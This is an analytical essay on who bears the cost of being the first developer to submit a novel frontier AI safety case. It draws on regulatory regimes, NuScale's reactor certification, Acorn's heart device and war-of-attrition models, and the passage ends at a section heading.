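# Who bears the cost of being first to submit a novel AI safety case

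## Safety cases, and what it means to be first with one

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The nuclear and aviation industries have used safety cases for decades. Since about 2024, researchers, governments and several AI companies have taken an interest in using them for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. A developer normally writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to release a model publicly. A reviewer, who might be a regulator, a government testing body or an independent evaluator, then judges it.

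The first developer to submit a new kind of safety case has no accepted example to work from, so it must learn by trial and error what will satisfy the reviewer. Later developers can copy much of what worked. Economists call it an information spillover when one firm pays to produce knowledge that others use for free. How much the first developer pays depends a good deal on what it has to submit and whether anyone can reject it, and neither is settled yet for frontier AI.

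### Claim, argument and evidence

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches what a safety case might look like for a present-day AI model that anyone with a free online account can use. In the sketch, the developer claims that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk, defined as a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event that kills at least a thousand people. The developer argues that the model is too weak to do serious harm even if it tried. Experts help to set red lines, which are levels of ability below which a model could not cause a catastrophe, and the developer then shows that the model has not crossed any of them. The evidence is a set of test results, a report from outside red-teamers (people who try to make the model misbehave), a record of how the experts chose the red lines, and a forecast of how far users could improve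 the model after release.

The claim holds only within limits, which Buhl and colleagues call the scope of the case and count as a separate component. Their sketch allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and add-on software, plus some further training. Once the model exceeds those allowances, the developer has to write a new case.

The argument is the easiest of the three parts to leave out. Suppose a model fails a long test on laboratory biology. Someone still has to explain why that test was the right one, why failing it predicts that the model would also fail when used by a determined person, and how a handful of such results could support a figure like one in ten million, which no practical amount of testing could measure directly. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that their sketch would be sound, even for near-term systems.

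Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, found this gap in published work. In one template for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks, the claim that the system poses no risk of a novel attack rests directly on evidence, with no reasoning in between. Feakins and colleagues work in safety assurance, the engineering discipline that developed safety cases. Their larger complaint is that most AI safety cases start from a finished model and argue that testing turned up nothing bad, whereas assurance engineers begin the case when design begins and maintain it until the operator retires the system. They give the example of an aircraft, which is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and only partly because test planes did not crash.

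If a reviewer shares the assurance engineers' view, a developer that goes first and starts its case after training may find that it can no longer collect some of the evidence. It would have to reconstruct decisions that nobody wrote down, or train again. A later developer would know to keep records from the start.

### From British nuclear plants to AI

According to Feakins and colleagues, British nuclear regulation was the first to formally adopt the safety case, in 1965. Buhl and colleagues say the method spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people in energy, petrochemicals and transport to doubt that following fixed design rules was enough.

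Under fixed rules, the regulator decides what a safe design looks like and the company follows the instructions. Under a safety-case regime, the regulator sets a goal and the company chooses how to show that it has met it. This flexibility is valuable in AI, where a rule can go out of date within months. But it also leaves companies to work out what an adequate demonstration would be. The first company to try does most of that work, which is part of the cost of going first.

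The burden of proof makes being first harder. The system is assumed to be unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument otherwise, so a question that nobody knows how to answer counts against the developer. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence either way. Critics have objected that safety cases can give false assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write and review.

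### Frameworks, system cards and risk reports

Frontier developers already publish a good deal of safety paperwork, and not much of it amounts to a safety case.

A company safety framework is a policy that sets out which capabilities the developer would regard as dangerous, how it will test for them and what extra precautions it will take if a model has them. The framework applies to all the company's frontier models, whereas a safety case concerns one system. A developer can base a safety case on its framework by arguing that the new model stays below every threshold in the policy. Buhl and colleagues point out that this argument would show only that the company had kept to its own rules. The case must also justify those rules by explaining why a model below the thresholds is safe enough to release in the way the company intends.

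A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe what the model can do, how the developer tested it and how it behaved. Much of the evidence for a safety case could come from a system card, though the card doesn't have to do more than describe.

Risk reports come closer to safety cases, and the boundary between the two is not sharp. In a risk report, a developer assesses the danger its models pose at a particular date, sometimes with a lot of argument. One workable way to tell the two apart is to ask what happens if a step in the reasoning fails. A safety case has to conclude that the system is safe enough, so a reviewer who shows that a necessary step fails has a reason to refuse the release. A risk report can conclude that a danger is moderate or uncertain and still be a good risk report.

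### Three ways of being first

"First" is ambiguous here, and the ambiguity matters because the costs fall differently in each sense.

When a developer has the first product of its kind, such as a model that can run a long cyberattack without human help, the main difficulty is working out what could go wrong, because nobody has had such a system to study.

A developer may instead be the first to make a new kind of argument. Buhl and colleagues expect the arguments to change as models improve. A safety case that relies on a model lacking dangerous abilities stops working once the model has them. The developer must then argue that its safeguards prevent misuse, or that the model will not use those abilities to cause a catastrophe. They say that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of such systems, and that doing so will first require significant research into new safety techniques.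 A company might have to pay for that research even though its model does nothing that a rival's does not.

The case may also be the first that a given reviewer has seen. Even if both the product and the argument are familiar elsewhere, the developer does not know what evidence this reviewer wants or in what form, a problem called content-and-format uncertainty.

An invented example shows that a company can be first in one sense but not in another. A company called Alder builds the first model that could give real help to someone planning a biological attack. It argues that its filters and account checks stop that help from reaching the wrong people, and the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests models by voluntary agreement, finds the argument persuasive. Alder is first with both the product and the argument. Eight months later a competitor, Birch, has a model of about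 the same ability and borrows Alder's reasoning, but takes it to the European Commission's AI Office, which in this story has never assessed an argument based on safeguards. The officials ask whether the filters work equally well in every official language of the EU, a question Alder never had to answer. Birch pays for the tests, so when Alder brings its own model to Europe the following spring, it is a follower there even though it invented the argument.

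"First submitter" should mean the developer that first puts a new kind of safety case before a reviewer who could reject it or demand changes. A "follower" is a developer that submits later and can use what the first submission revealed. By this definition, Alder paid for the research but was not a first submitter in London, because the institute had no power to refuse it anything. Birch faced at least some risk of rejection in Brussels.

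### What developers have to submit in December 2026

The number of possible first submitters depends on which reviewers have real power. The main rules and commitments on frontier AI in Europe, the United States and Britain give nobody a general duty to approve a safety case before a developer releases a model.

The European Union comes nearest to requiring a safety case. Under its AI Act, companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that covers the largest models, must evaluate those models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Companies may sign the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, as a way of showing that they comply. Signatories must also write a safety framework for the whole company and a report on each model. In the report, the developer must justify in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable and describe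 the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This report is a safety case in substance, because it contains a claim, an argument with evidence and a stated scope. There is a lighter route for models similar to one already assessed.

Developers can release a model without the AI Office's approval. But since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, require changes, restrict or recall the model, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The first company to submit a novel safety case in Europe therefore risks rejection after release, when changes cost more. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. A company that does not sign has to show compliance some other way, with even less guidance about what officials will accept.

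The American state laws require frameworks and reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a report with each new frontier model that includes a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving government bodies the means to check what they say. The state's attorney general can seek penalties from a company that fails to publish, makes false statements or breaks its own framework. No official can reject a framework for being too weak, so a developer that writes an unusual one learns little about whether it would have passed a critical review.

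SB 53 inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, as Singer and colleagues note. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers (2026) reported in *New York RAISE Act* that developers with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to a million dollars for a first violation. The act again attaches penalties to a framework, without a step at which an official accepts or rejects a case for a model. Illinois's SB 315 goes further in one respect, by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) identified it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* as the first state law to do so. An auditor is at least an outsider with a duty to form a judgement, but the audits are annual and not tied to model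 releases, so an unfavourable finding could easily come months after a model had reached the public.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the federal accord, signed at the White House in September 2026, as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as an instruction to "police yourselves". The accord initially had no deadlines, but the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to some in December, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January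 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee that will review compliance.

None of these commitments requires an argument that a particular model is safe enough. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline. A board committee could still require safety cases from its own company, and Buhl and colleagues consider such internal use worthwhile. Competitors would learn nothing unless the company published the result.

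Britain, where the safety case began, has no frontier AI statute. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in the country's arrangements. They include a lack of definitions of acceptable risk, independent verification, "safety-proof evidence before release" and powers to restrict or halt deployment. Filling those four gaps would give Britain most of what a safety-case regime needs: a standard to meet, a submission, a reviewer and the power to block deployment. For now, the report binds nobody. The AI Security Institute is not a regulator, and the committee warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee the institute access to new models before release.

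The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, addressed part of this at a hearing on 30 November, where he offered four principles for AI safety: human control, transparency, independent verification and the use of AI for good (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). For independent verification, outside experts would check whether developers are managing risks effectively, and might work inside the companies. Burnham did not say what would happen if the experts were unconvinced. Byrne, who chairs the committee behind the November report, asked whether companies would accept these principles, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an evaluator's published assessment. Burnham replied that people at the leading companies, including Anthropic, had themselves been saying that intervention was needed. The redactions matter for later developers as well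 as the public, because a company that controls what its evaluator may publish also controls how much its competitors can learn from its going first.

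## What the first submitter pays, and who else pays

The first developer to submit a novel safety case can face six burdens. It has to design the argument, produce evidence that may turn out to be unnecessary, wait for a decision, redo work after the reviewer's questions, and disclose information to rivals and possible litigants. It also risks a refusal that becomes the precedent for everyone else. Later developers bear some of these burdens too, so the cost of being first is only what the developer would have saved by submitting the same case second.

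### Six costs

Designing the argument is mostly a one-off cost that falls on the first submitter. In the invented example above, Alder paid for that work and Birch reused the reasoning. Birch still had to check that the argument fitted its own model, which is a smaller job.

Every developer has to produce evidence, but the first also produces some without knowing whether the reviewer will want it. Birch, for example, paid to test its filters in every official EU language. Later developers can skip these tests if officials never ask for them again, but will have to pay for them too if they become a standard requirement. Birch couldn't know which would happen when it commissioned the tests.

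The first submitter can expect to wait longer than later ones because the reviewer is also learning. Studies of medical devices have measured this extra wait. While it waits, the developer pays its staff and lenders without selling anything, and a competitor may catch up.

Rework begins when the reviewer asks a question the developer did not foresee. It may mean a new test, a rewritten argument or a change to the product. Most developers will have to do some rework, but a later submitter that can read the earlier questions can answer them in advance. Rework takes staff time even when the launch date doesn't move, so it is worth counting separately from delay.

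Disclosing a safety case to rivals mainly hurts a developer with something worth copying, which is often the first submitter. Disclosure to litigants is a problem for every developer, because a lawyer for someone the system had harmed would want to read the company's record of which dangers it knew about and why it thought them acceptable.

The risk of refusal is harder to estimate. If a reviewer turns down a new kind of case, the first submitter loses its launch. The reviewer normally has to give reasons, so other developers can learn what to avoid without losing a launch themselves. But those developers can also lose if the objection applies to every case of that type.

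### NuScale's reactor

NuScale Power was the first company to get a small modular reactor design certified in the United States. Certification means that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has approved a design before anyone proposes to build it at a particular site. The application serves much the same purpose as a safety case, though American law doesn't call it that.

According to Atomic Insights' *History Made as NuScale Files First SMR Application With U.S. Nuke Regulators*, NuScale started talking to the NRC in 2008 and paid it more than $11 million for 43,000 hours of its time before filing. The application ran to about 12,000 pages, with more than two million further pages available for the NRC to inspect. The NRC accepted the application for review in March 2017.

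NuScale said it spent over 500 million dollars and two million labour hours developing the information for its application (World Nuclear News, *NuScale SMR receives US design certification approval*). Thomas Bergman, the company's head of regulatory affairs, gave a similar figure for development and review together (Bergman 2021, *Lessons-Learned from the Design Certification Review*). Both figures come from the company, and Bergman gave his while arguing for cheaper reviews.

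The regulator's fees were only about a seventh of this total. Gilbert, Greenwald and Ibarra (2021), in *Unlocking Advanced Nuclear Innovation*, estimated them at 70 million dollars, which is about the cost of 250,000 staff hours at the roughly 280 dollars an hour that the NRC was charging. Fees were also a fairly small part of the supposed 800 million dollar licensing cost of an earlier reactor project. The NRC's *Counting the Costs on Advanced Reactor Reviews* (2015) explained that most of that sum was the designer's own spending on developing and testing the design.

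Only part of the half a billion dollars was the cost of going first, because any company designing a reactor has to do most of that engineering, and a second applicant with a different design would have to do it again. As a rough comparison, the NRC's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2025) gives a range of 108,000 to 257,104 staff hours for six completed design certifications, with an average of 179,395. NuScale's review took just over 250,000 hours, about 70,000 more than the average, and those extra hours come to some 20 million dollars at the same hourly rate. I put little weight on that figure, because some of the other designs were also new in their day and reviews have grown longer over time. It also leaves out the company's own extra work, which probably cost more.

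Some of that extra work came from rules written for much bigger reactors. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *Lessons from NuScale's Design Certification Process*, NuScale needed 17 exemptions from them and had to justify each one. An AI developer would have less of this work because there are few detailed rules it could need an exemption from.

The NRC staff finished their safety review in 41 months, one less than planned, but the certification rule did not take effect until February 2023, almost six years after the NRC had accepted the application. The staff had given NuScale a schedule but no estimate of the hours they would bill, so NuScale had in effect agreed to pay an open-ended bill. The staff exceeded their internal estimates.

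The two sides disagree about why there was so much rework. The NRC staff say in *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022) that NuScale applied before finishing the design. It had not completed the required piping design, and tests of a new valve in the emergency cooling system led to many design changes during the review. The staff tracked 29 especially difficult issues, some of which arose because the design or the supporting information was incomplete.

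Bergman blames unclear and shifting requirements. He says no rule defined a "credible" accident, so NuScale had to analyse accidents far less likely than one in a million per reactor per year, the level at which the commission had said an event stops being credible. If he is right, NuScale had to produce a lot of unnecessary evidence. He also says the company often gave way on points it thought had no safety benefit, to keep the review moving, because there was no established way to appeal. The NRC staff reply that applicants can take a dispute to senior managers or to the commissioners, and that a formal appeal process would itself take time and money.

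Both accounts could be true of different issues. Filing with an unfinished design would be expensive for any applicant, whether or not it was first. The cost of finding out during the review how the staff interpret a word is much closer to purely a cost of going first, if the next applicant can use the answer.

### What later applicants could reuse

Anyone who wants to build a NuScale plant can cite the certified design instead of proving it safe again. The certification lasts 15 years, according to NEI's *NuScale Makes History with Filing for SMR Design Approval*. But the NRC left three issues open, including the stability of the steam generator. Companies that build the plant will have to resolve them, so part of the first submitter's work passes to its customers.

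A rival with a different reactor benefits less from the certification than from what the regulator learned. After the review, the NRC staff recommended that later applicants keep using several of NuScale's methods, such as sending the regulator an early list of where the design departs from the usual rules. The staff also changed their own practice, giving Kairos Power, which applied to build a test reactor called Hermes, a 21-month schedule and an estimate of the staff resources its review would take. Gilbert and colleagues conclude that early applicants subsidize later ones, because they pay by the hour while the NRC trains its staff and develops its procedures.

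That is a reasonable account of who pays for the learning, but later applicants don't necessarily pay less in total. Bergman complains that the burden has risen steadily from one applicant to the next. His example is radiation shielding where pipes pass through a wall. Earlier applicants could leave the details until the final design stage, but NuScale could not. NEI, the industry's trade body, similarly complains in *Industry Finds NRC’s New Reactor Reviews Inefficient* that the cost of design certification reviews more than quadrupled in 20 years. Both have an interest in lower fees, but the shielding example is specific, and in that case the precedent did not protect NuScale.

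NuScale's own next application also had early problems. IEER (2023), a research group critical of the project, reports that the NRC sent the company a letter in November 2022 with 99 "significant" observations on its draft documents. The public version of the letter completely blacks out 11 of them, which concern accidents and sudden changes in the reactor's operation. Such redactions limit what a company discloses to rivals and litigants, but also what the next applicant can learn.

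### Acorn's heart device

Acorn Cardiovascular, a small company in Minnesota, made a mesh sleeve called CorCap that surgeons fit around a failing heart to stop it from swelling. Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, repeats an account of Acorn from a 2009 paper by Aaron Chatterji. In 2002, Acorn thought it was close to approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency instead recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million.

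Press reports from the time suggest that the 30 million dollars was not all extra. BioWorld put the cost of Acorn's trial since it began in 2000 at nearly 30 million, so the sum probably includes work that Acorn would have had to do anyway. BioWorld also reported that Acorn's chief executive, Lunsford, estimated that another trial would take three years and cost 15 to 20 million dollars, though he was arguing against having to do one.

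Acorn Cardiovascular said it had designed its trial, including the criteria for success, with input from the FDA's device centre. It submitted the results from 300 patients in 2004. An advisory panel voted against approval in June 2005, and a second panel, set up to resolve disputes between companies and the agency, did the same in December 2006. Both wanted more clinical data. According to Acorn, the FDA then agreed to consider approval after a further trial of only 50 patients.

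The smaller trial mattered because Acorn could not have afforded another large one, and Lunsford had said that everything in the company depended on this approval. A long delay can damage a company with one product as much as a refusal, and Acorn kept going because investors put in more money. The Star Tribune's *$22 million to help Acorn fund heart device* (2007) reported a new round of financing that December, when the device still had no American approval. NuScale, by contrast, could spread its costs across a large industrial backer and the federal government.

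The panels may still have been right. One member of the dispute panel said he saw no way to salvage the existing data without another trial. Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposed approval, pointed to Intergel, a surgical gel that had won a 4–0 vote from the same kind of panel. The gel came off the market less than two years after the FDA approved it, following dozens of reports of harm, including three deaths.

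### Who pays the bill and who bears the loss

The company that pays an invoice often recovers the money from someone else, and some of the people who lose most are never billed. The table shows who pays each of the six costs at first and who may finally bear it.

| Cost | Who pays at first | Who may finally bear it |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the argument | The developer | Its shareholders |
| Evidence that proves unnecessary | The developer, sometimes with a public grant | Shareholders and taxpayers |
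| Delay | The developer, through lost sales and financing costs | Shareholders, and users who would have benefited from the product |
| Rework | The developer, and the reviewer if it does not charge for its time | Shareholders, customers left with open issues, and taxpayers or donors |
| Disclosure | The developer, through a lost lead or legal claims | Shareholders |
| Refusal | The developer | Shareholders, employees, and followers with a similar case |

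Customers bear less of a cost that only the first submitter pays than of one that every developer pays. If every developer has to pay for a test, they can all raise prices to cover it. A cost that falls only on the first submitter is harder to pass on, because followers without that cost can undercut it. A first submitter can still pass it on if it has a long enough lead to charge more before anyone catches up.

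Taxpayers can also pay part of the first submitter's costs. The Department of Energy's *NRC Approves First U.S. Small Modular Reactor Design* credits the approval to more than 400 million dollars of federal funding since 2014. That money was for small modular reactors in general, so not all of it went to NuScale. But Gilbert and colleagues say that a significant part of NuScale's share went to the NRC's fees and the engineering work connected with them. Those fees go to the Treasury, so some of the federal money given to support innovation returned to the government as payment for regulation.

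Other regulators charge applicants a smaller share of the cost of review. Gilbert and colleagues note that the Federal Aviation Administration charges manufacturers nothing to certify an aircraft design and gets most of its budget from taxes on air travel, so passengers pay for the reviewers. Fees cover a little over 40 per cent of the FDA's spending, and taxpayers fund the rest. Even in nuclear power, the present arrangement is fairly recent. In 1968 the licence fees for a large reactor came to about 314,000 dollars in 2020 money, less than half a per cent of the estimate for NuScale.

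In Britain, taxpayers pay for whatever the AI Security Institute learns from an early safety case. If a nonprofit evaluator reviews a case without charging the developer, its donors cover part of the cost of going first, and its staff have less time for other projects. If the evaluator does charge, the developer pays, and the evaluator may be reluctant to displease a client.

The public bears the loss if a reviewer wrongly accepts the first case. Patients suffered the harm from Intergel, whatever its maker paid afterwards. A frontier AI system might injure people who do not use it, and the damage could exceed what the developer can compensate. Later submitters could add to the harm by copying the accepted argument before anyone finds the mistake. A first submitter that counts only its own costs will ignore the public's loss, so it may spend too little on checking its argument.

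### What this means for the price of an AI safety case

These sums can't be converted into a price for a frontier AI safety case. A reactor company has to build and test physical parts, while an AI developer can rerun many of its tests on a finished model. Delay may matter more in AI, because a model can lose its lead in the months a reactor company would spend on a single round of questions. Some costs of an AI safety case may have no close equivalent in the nuclear industry. Buhl and colleagues say that the methods for writing frontier AI safety cases are still at an early stage, and that both developers and regulators need to build the capacity to review them. The first submitter might have to help pay to develop those methods and build that capacity before its own case could be properly reviewed.

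A useful cost figure would have to separate work done for the reviewer from work the developer would have done anyway. Someone costing one of Anthropic's risk reports, for instance, would need to know which tests the company ran for outside readers and which it needed for its own decisions. The total safety budget would be misleading in the same way as NuScale's half a billion dollars. Showing how much the first submission saved a later submitter would also require a comparable figure from that submitter.

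Without numbers of that kind, it isn't possible to say whether going first with an AI safety case costs a trivial fraction of a model's budget or enough to make a company hold back, or whether most of the burden comes from staff time, delay or the risk of refusal. The breakdown matters for policy because a grant towards staff time would do little for a company that mainly fears losing six months to a competitor.

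## When firms wait for someone else to go first

A developer that expects a rival to submit a new kind of safety case soon has a reason to hold back its own. If the rival thinks the same way, neither submits, and both lose sales until one does. Economists call this a waiting game, or a war of attrition. The biologist John Maynard Smith analysed it in the 1970s as a contest between animals. Economists have since applied it to strikes and delayed budget reforms, and *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing* (Bilodeau and Slivinski, 1994) applies it to who ends up running a university department.

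### Learning at someone else's expense

The waiting starts with an information spillover. Hausmann and Rodrik (2002), in *Economic Development as Self-Discovery*, asked why entrepreneurs in developing countries start so few new kinds of business. Nobody knows in advance whether a country can grow flowers or sew shirts cheaply enough to export them, so somebody has to set up a firm to find out. An entrepreneur who fails bears the whole loss, while one who succeeds soon faces competitors who learned that the business works without spending anything.

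In 1969, for example, an American businessman and his partners put $100,000 into Floramerica, a Colombian flower company. Its annual sales reached $50 million by 1986, and by 1990 Colombia had about 250 flower exporters. One of Floramerica's founders had left after two years and helped many of them get started.

Floramerica did well despite its imitators, so copying doesn't always ruin a pioneer. Hausmann and Rodrik worry more about the ventures that nobody starts, which are hard to count. They add that if they are right, the new firms we do see will tend to be hard to copy, so a survey of existing firms could understate the problem. Safety cases raise the same difficulty, because a case that a company decided not to submit leaves no public record.

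In Hausmann and Rodrik's model, the pioneer has the market to itself for a limited time. Nobody invests if that period shrinks to nothing, and too many people invest if it lasts very long, because they are chasing monopoly profits. The developer with the first approved safety case has a similar period, which ends when a rival gets a copy approved.

*Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) studies people who can learn from each other's trials, like gamblers who play identical slot machines and can see one another's winnings. Each gambler is tempted to save money by watching the others play. But a gambler may also play more now if an early result would persuade the others to join in, since their results would then be useful too. The paper calls this the encouragement effect. A first submitter benefits from it only if later developers add something new that the first submitter can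 see. If Birch published the results of its language tests, for example, Alder could use them. The first submitter learns nothing from a follower that copies its case and publishes nothing.

A company may also wait because it worries that others won't follow. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in the 1980s that an industry can stay with an old technical standard even when every firm would gain if they all switched, because no firm is sure the others would follow. A developer that submits a safety case in a new format takes a similar risk, because it will have to rewrite the case if the reviewer and the other developers later settle on a different format.

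*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes other ways to reach a common standard, including negotiating in a committee and following a leader, each of which takes time and money. Developers could negotiate a template for safety cases this way, but someone would still have to be the first to fill it in with evidence and find out whether a reviewer accepted it.

### Cedar and Elm

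In an invented example, two companies, Cedar and Elm, have similar AI models, and neither may sell its model until a reviewer accepts a safety case for it. The first case costs 30 million dollars to prepare, and the other company can then copy it for 10 million. The company that goes first gains 5 million from its head start in the market. Going first therefore costs a net 25 million, which is 15 million more than going second. Each company loses 1.5 million in profit for every month without an approved case.

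For simplicity, suppose that the reviewer accepts a case as soon as it arrives, and that if both companies try to submit at the same moment, a coin toss decides which goes first and the other copies.

Waiting another month costs Cedar 1.5 million dollars, and saves it 15 million only if Elm submits during that month. If the chance of this is 10 per cent, the expected saving is 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 million, exactly what the month costs, so Cedar has no reason to prefer either waiting or submitting. Cedar would wait if the chance were higher and submit at once if it were lower.

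Elm is in the same position. If the two companies behave alike, each must therefore submit at a rate that leaves the other indifferent:

rate = monthly cost of waiting ÷ advantage of going second = 1.5 ÷ 15 = 0.1 a month.

In the symmetric equilibrium, both companies follow the same strategy and neither can do better by changing its own. Their submission dates have to be unpredictable, because if both planned to submit on 1 March, either could save money by waiting until 2 March and copying the other. The companies don't have to deliberately randomize. Each company's date depends on budgets and internal arguments that its rival can't see, so it may look random from outside.

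If two companies each submit at a rate of 0.1 a month, their combined rate is 0.2, and the first case arrives after 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 months on average. The chance that neither has submitted after a year is about 9 per cent.

Over an average of five months, the two companies together lose 2 × 1.5 × 5 = 15 million dollars, which is the whole advantage of being second. Cedar spends an average of 7.5 million for an even chance of saving 15 million, and that chance is worth 7.5 million. On average, it would have done just as well by submitting on the first day. *Mixed-Strategy Equilibria in the War of Attrition under Uncertainty* (2022) shows that neither player gains anything from the war on average, even when the payoffs change unpredictably over time.

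More companies make the wait longer. Suppose there are six, and the five that don't go first can all copy for 10 million dollars. Cedar is still indifferent between submitting and waiting when there is a 10 per cent chance each month that another company will submit, but five rivals share that chance, so each submits at a rate of 0.02 a month. The combined rate falls to 0.12 a month, and the average wait rises to more than eight months. The companies' joint losses come to 75 million dollars.

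Cedar and Elm could also avoid the wait. If Cedar is convinced that Elm will never go first, its best choice is to submit on the first day, and Elm's best choice is then to copy. This is also an equilibrium, as is the same arrangement with the roles reversed. Acemoglu, Bimpikis and Ozdaglar (*Experimentation, Patents, and Innovation*, 2008) find both kinds of equilibrium, symmetric and asymmetric, in a model of firms that can copy each other's successful projects. They consider the symmetric kind more natural because the asymmetric kind depends on both firms already agreeing about which of them will wait.

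### A payment from the follower

If whoever copies the first case must pay its author 7.5 million dollars, going first costs 25 − 7.5 = 17.5 million and going second costs 10 + 7.5 = 17.5 million. Neither company gains by waiting, and each month of delay still costs 1.5 million, so both are ready to submit at once. Each company, including the one that pays, ends up 7.5 million dollars better off than in the waiting game. The follower won't try to avoid the payment by writing its own case, because that would cost 30 million.

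Acemoglu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. In their model, symmetric equilibria always involve delay, and a payment fixed in advance from the copier to the innovator can produce the best outcome for society, while subsidies typically can't. The payment works better because an innovator receives it only when somebody copies the innovation. With Cedar and Elm, a public grant reserved for the first submitter would have to be 15 million dollars to end the waiting. The follower's payment can be half as large because it raises the cost of going second as well as lowering the cost of going first.

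Whoever sets the payment has to know roughly what going second is worth. A payment of 5 million would still leave going second with an advantage of 5 million, and the average wait would be almost two months. With a payment of 10 million, each company would rather go first.

Making the case harder to copy also ends the waiting, but it helps the companies less. If copying cost 25 million dollars, Cedar and Elm would have no reason to wait, but each would still lose 25 million, the same as its average loss in the waiting game. They would spend the money on duplicated work instead of losing it in delayed sales, whereas the payment keeps the money in the industry.

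### When waiting turns into a race, or never ends

The table shows how the wait changes when only one feature of the example changes. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Change to the example | Advantage of going second | Rate for each company, per month | Average wait for the first case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 0.1 | 5 months |
| Copying costs 20, not 10 | 5 | 0.3 | 1.7 months |
| Waiting costs 0.15 a month, not 1.5 | 15 | 0.01 | 50 months |
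| The follower pays the first submitter 7.5 | 0 | Submits at once | None |
| The head start earns 25, not 5 | −5 | Races to submit | None |
| Companies may sell without a case | 15 | 0 | Never submitted |

A race begins when the head start is worth more than 20 million dollars, the difference between the cost of writing a case and the cost of copying one. *Innovation and imitation incentives in dynamic duopoly* (Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel, 2014) describes the same switch, in which firms wait for each other when imitation is cheap and race to be first when it is expensive. The industry as a whole is worth most when the cost of imitation is in between, so that firms neither rush nor hold back. A race to submit safety cases would have another drawback, because a company in a hurry might cut back on tests that the reviewer had not thought to ask for.

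A lower monthly cost of waiting only makes the stand-off longer. When a month costs a tenth as much, the companies wait ten times as long and still lose 15 million dollars between them. Customers who would have benefited from the product also wait the extra months.

If companies may sell without a safety case, waiting costs them nothing, so the rate at which they submit cases to end a costly delay falls to zero. They might still submit one for other reasons. Most frontier AI developers are close to this position. The European Union is a partial exception, because a developer that has signed the Code of Practice can't wait for a rival to write a model report before writing its own. The developer can still avoid being first with a new kind of argument by relying on a familiar one, or by launching in Europe later.

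### When one company has more to lose

Suppose that Cedar loses 3 million dollars a month by waiting while Elm still loses 1.5 million. If both companies go on choosing unpredictable dates, Elm must now submit at a rate of 3 ÷ 15 = 0.2 a month to keep Cedar willing to wait, while Cedar's rate stays at 0.1. Elm therefore goes first two times out of three, although most people would expect Cedar to give in first because it loses more by waiting. *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition* (Myatt, 2005) calls this kind of result "quirky" and notes that earlier economists found it troubling.

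Adding a deadline gives a more sensible answer. Suppose both models will be obsolete in 24 months. Going first costs a net 25 million dollars, so it is worthwhile for Elm only if at least 17 months of sales remain. Cedar earns twice as much a month, so it needs little more than eight. After about month seven, Elm will therefore never go first, and Cedar, knowing this, would submit immediately. Just before month seven, Elm would rather wait a few days for Cedar to submit. Cedar knows this too, so it gains nothing by waiting then either. The same reasoning applies at every earlier date, so Cedar submits on the first day.

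Bilodeau and Slivinski prove this for any number of people. Other things being equal, the volunteer is whoever has the highest ratio of benefit to cost, is most impatient, or will enjoy the benefit the longest.

The argument depends on each company knowing the other's position. Myatt lets the players keep their stakes private and adds either a distant deadline or a tiny chance that a player will hold out forever. The player that others believe to be weaker then gives in almost at once, even if it is actually stronger. A later version, *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition* (Myatt, 2025), finds that small differences in perceived strength are enough for this to happen, and that a player usually looks stronger when others are less sure about it. A developer could therefore gain by hiding how badly it needs an early launch.

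If Myatt is right, long delays between companies that clearly differ need some other explanation. *Multiple-Player War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Values* (Li, 2023) makes such delays easier to explain. In Li's model, any player may be one that will never act, and the chance of this need not be tiny. At most one player might act at the start. With three or more players, some may do nothing at first, however much they have at stake, because they expect others to move soon. Players with lower costs or less patience still tend to go earlier.

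Li also finds that if others believe a player cares more about the result, they wait longer, expecting it to act, and so it goes earlier. An AI company with a reputation for taking safety seriously could be in this position. If its competitors expect it to write the first case out of conviction, they have less reason to write one themselves.

The company that loses more from delay can be expected to go first if its rivals know it loses more, and if there is a deadline or some chance that a rival will never submit. That company may not be the one best able to pay. Acorn, with its single heart device, would have been in a weak position in any waiting game.

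### Can rivals really copy a safety case?

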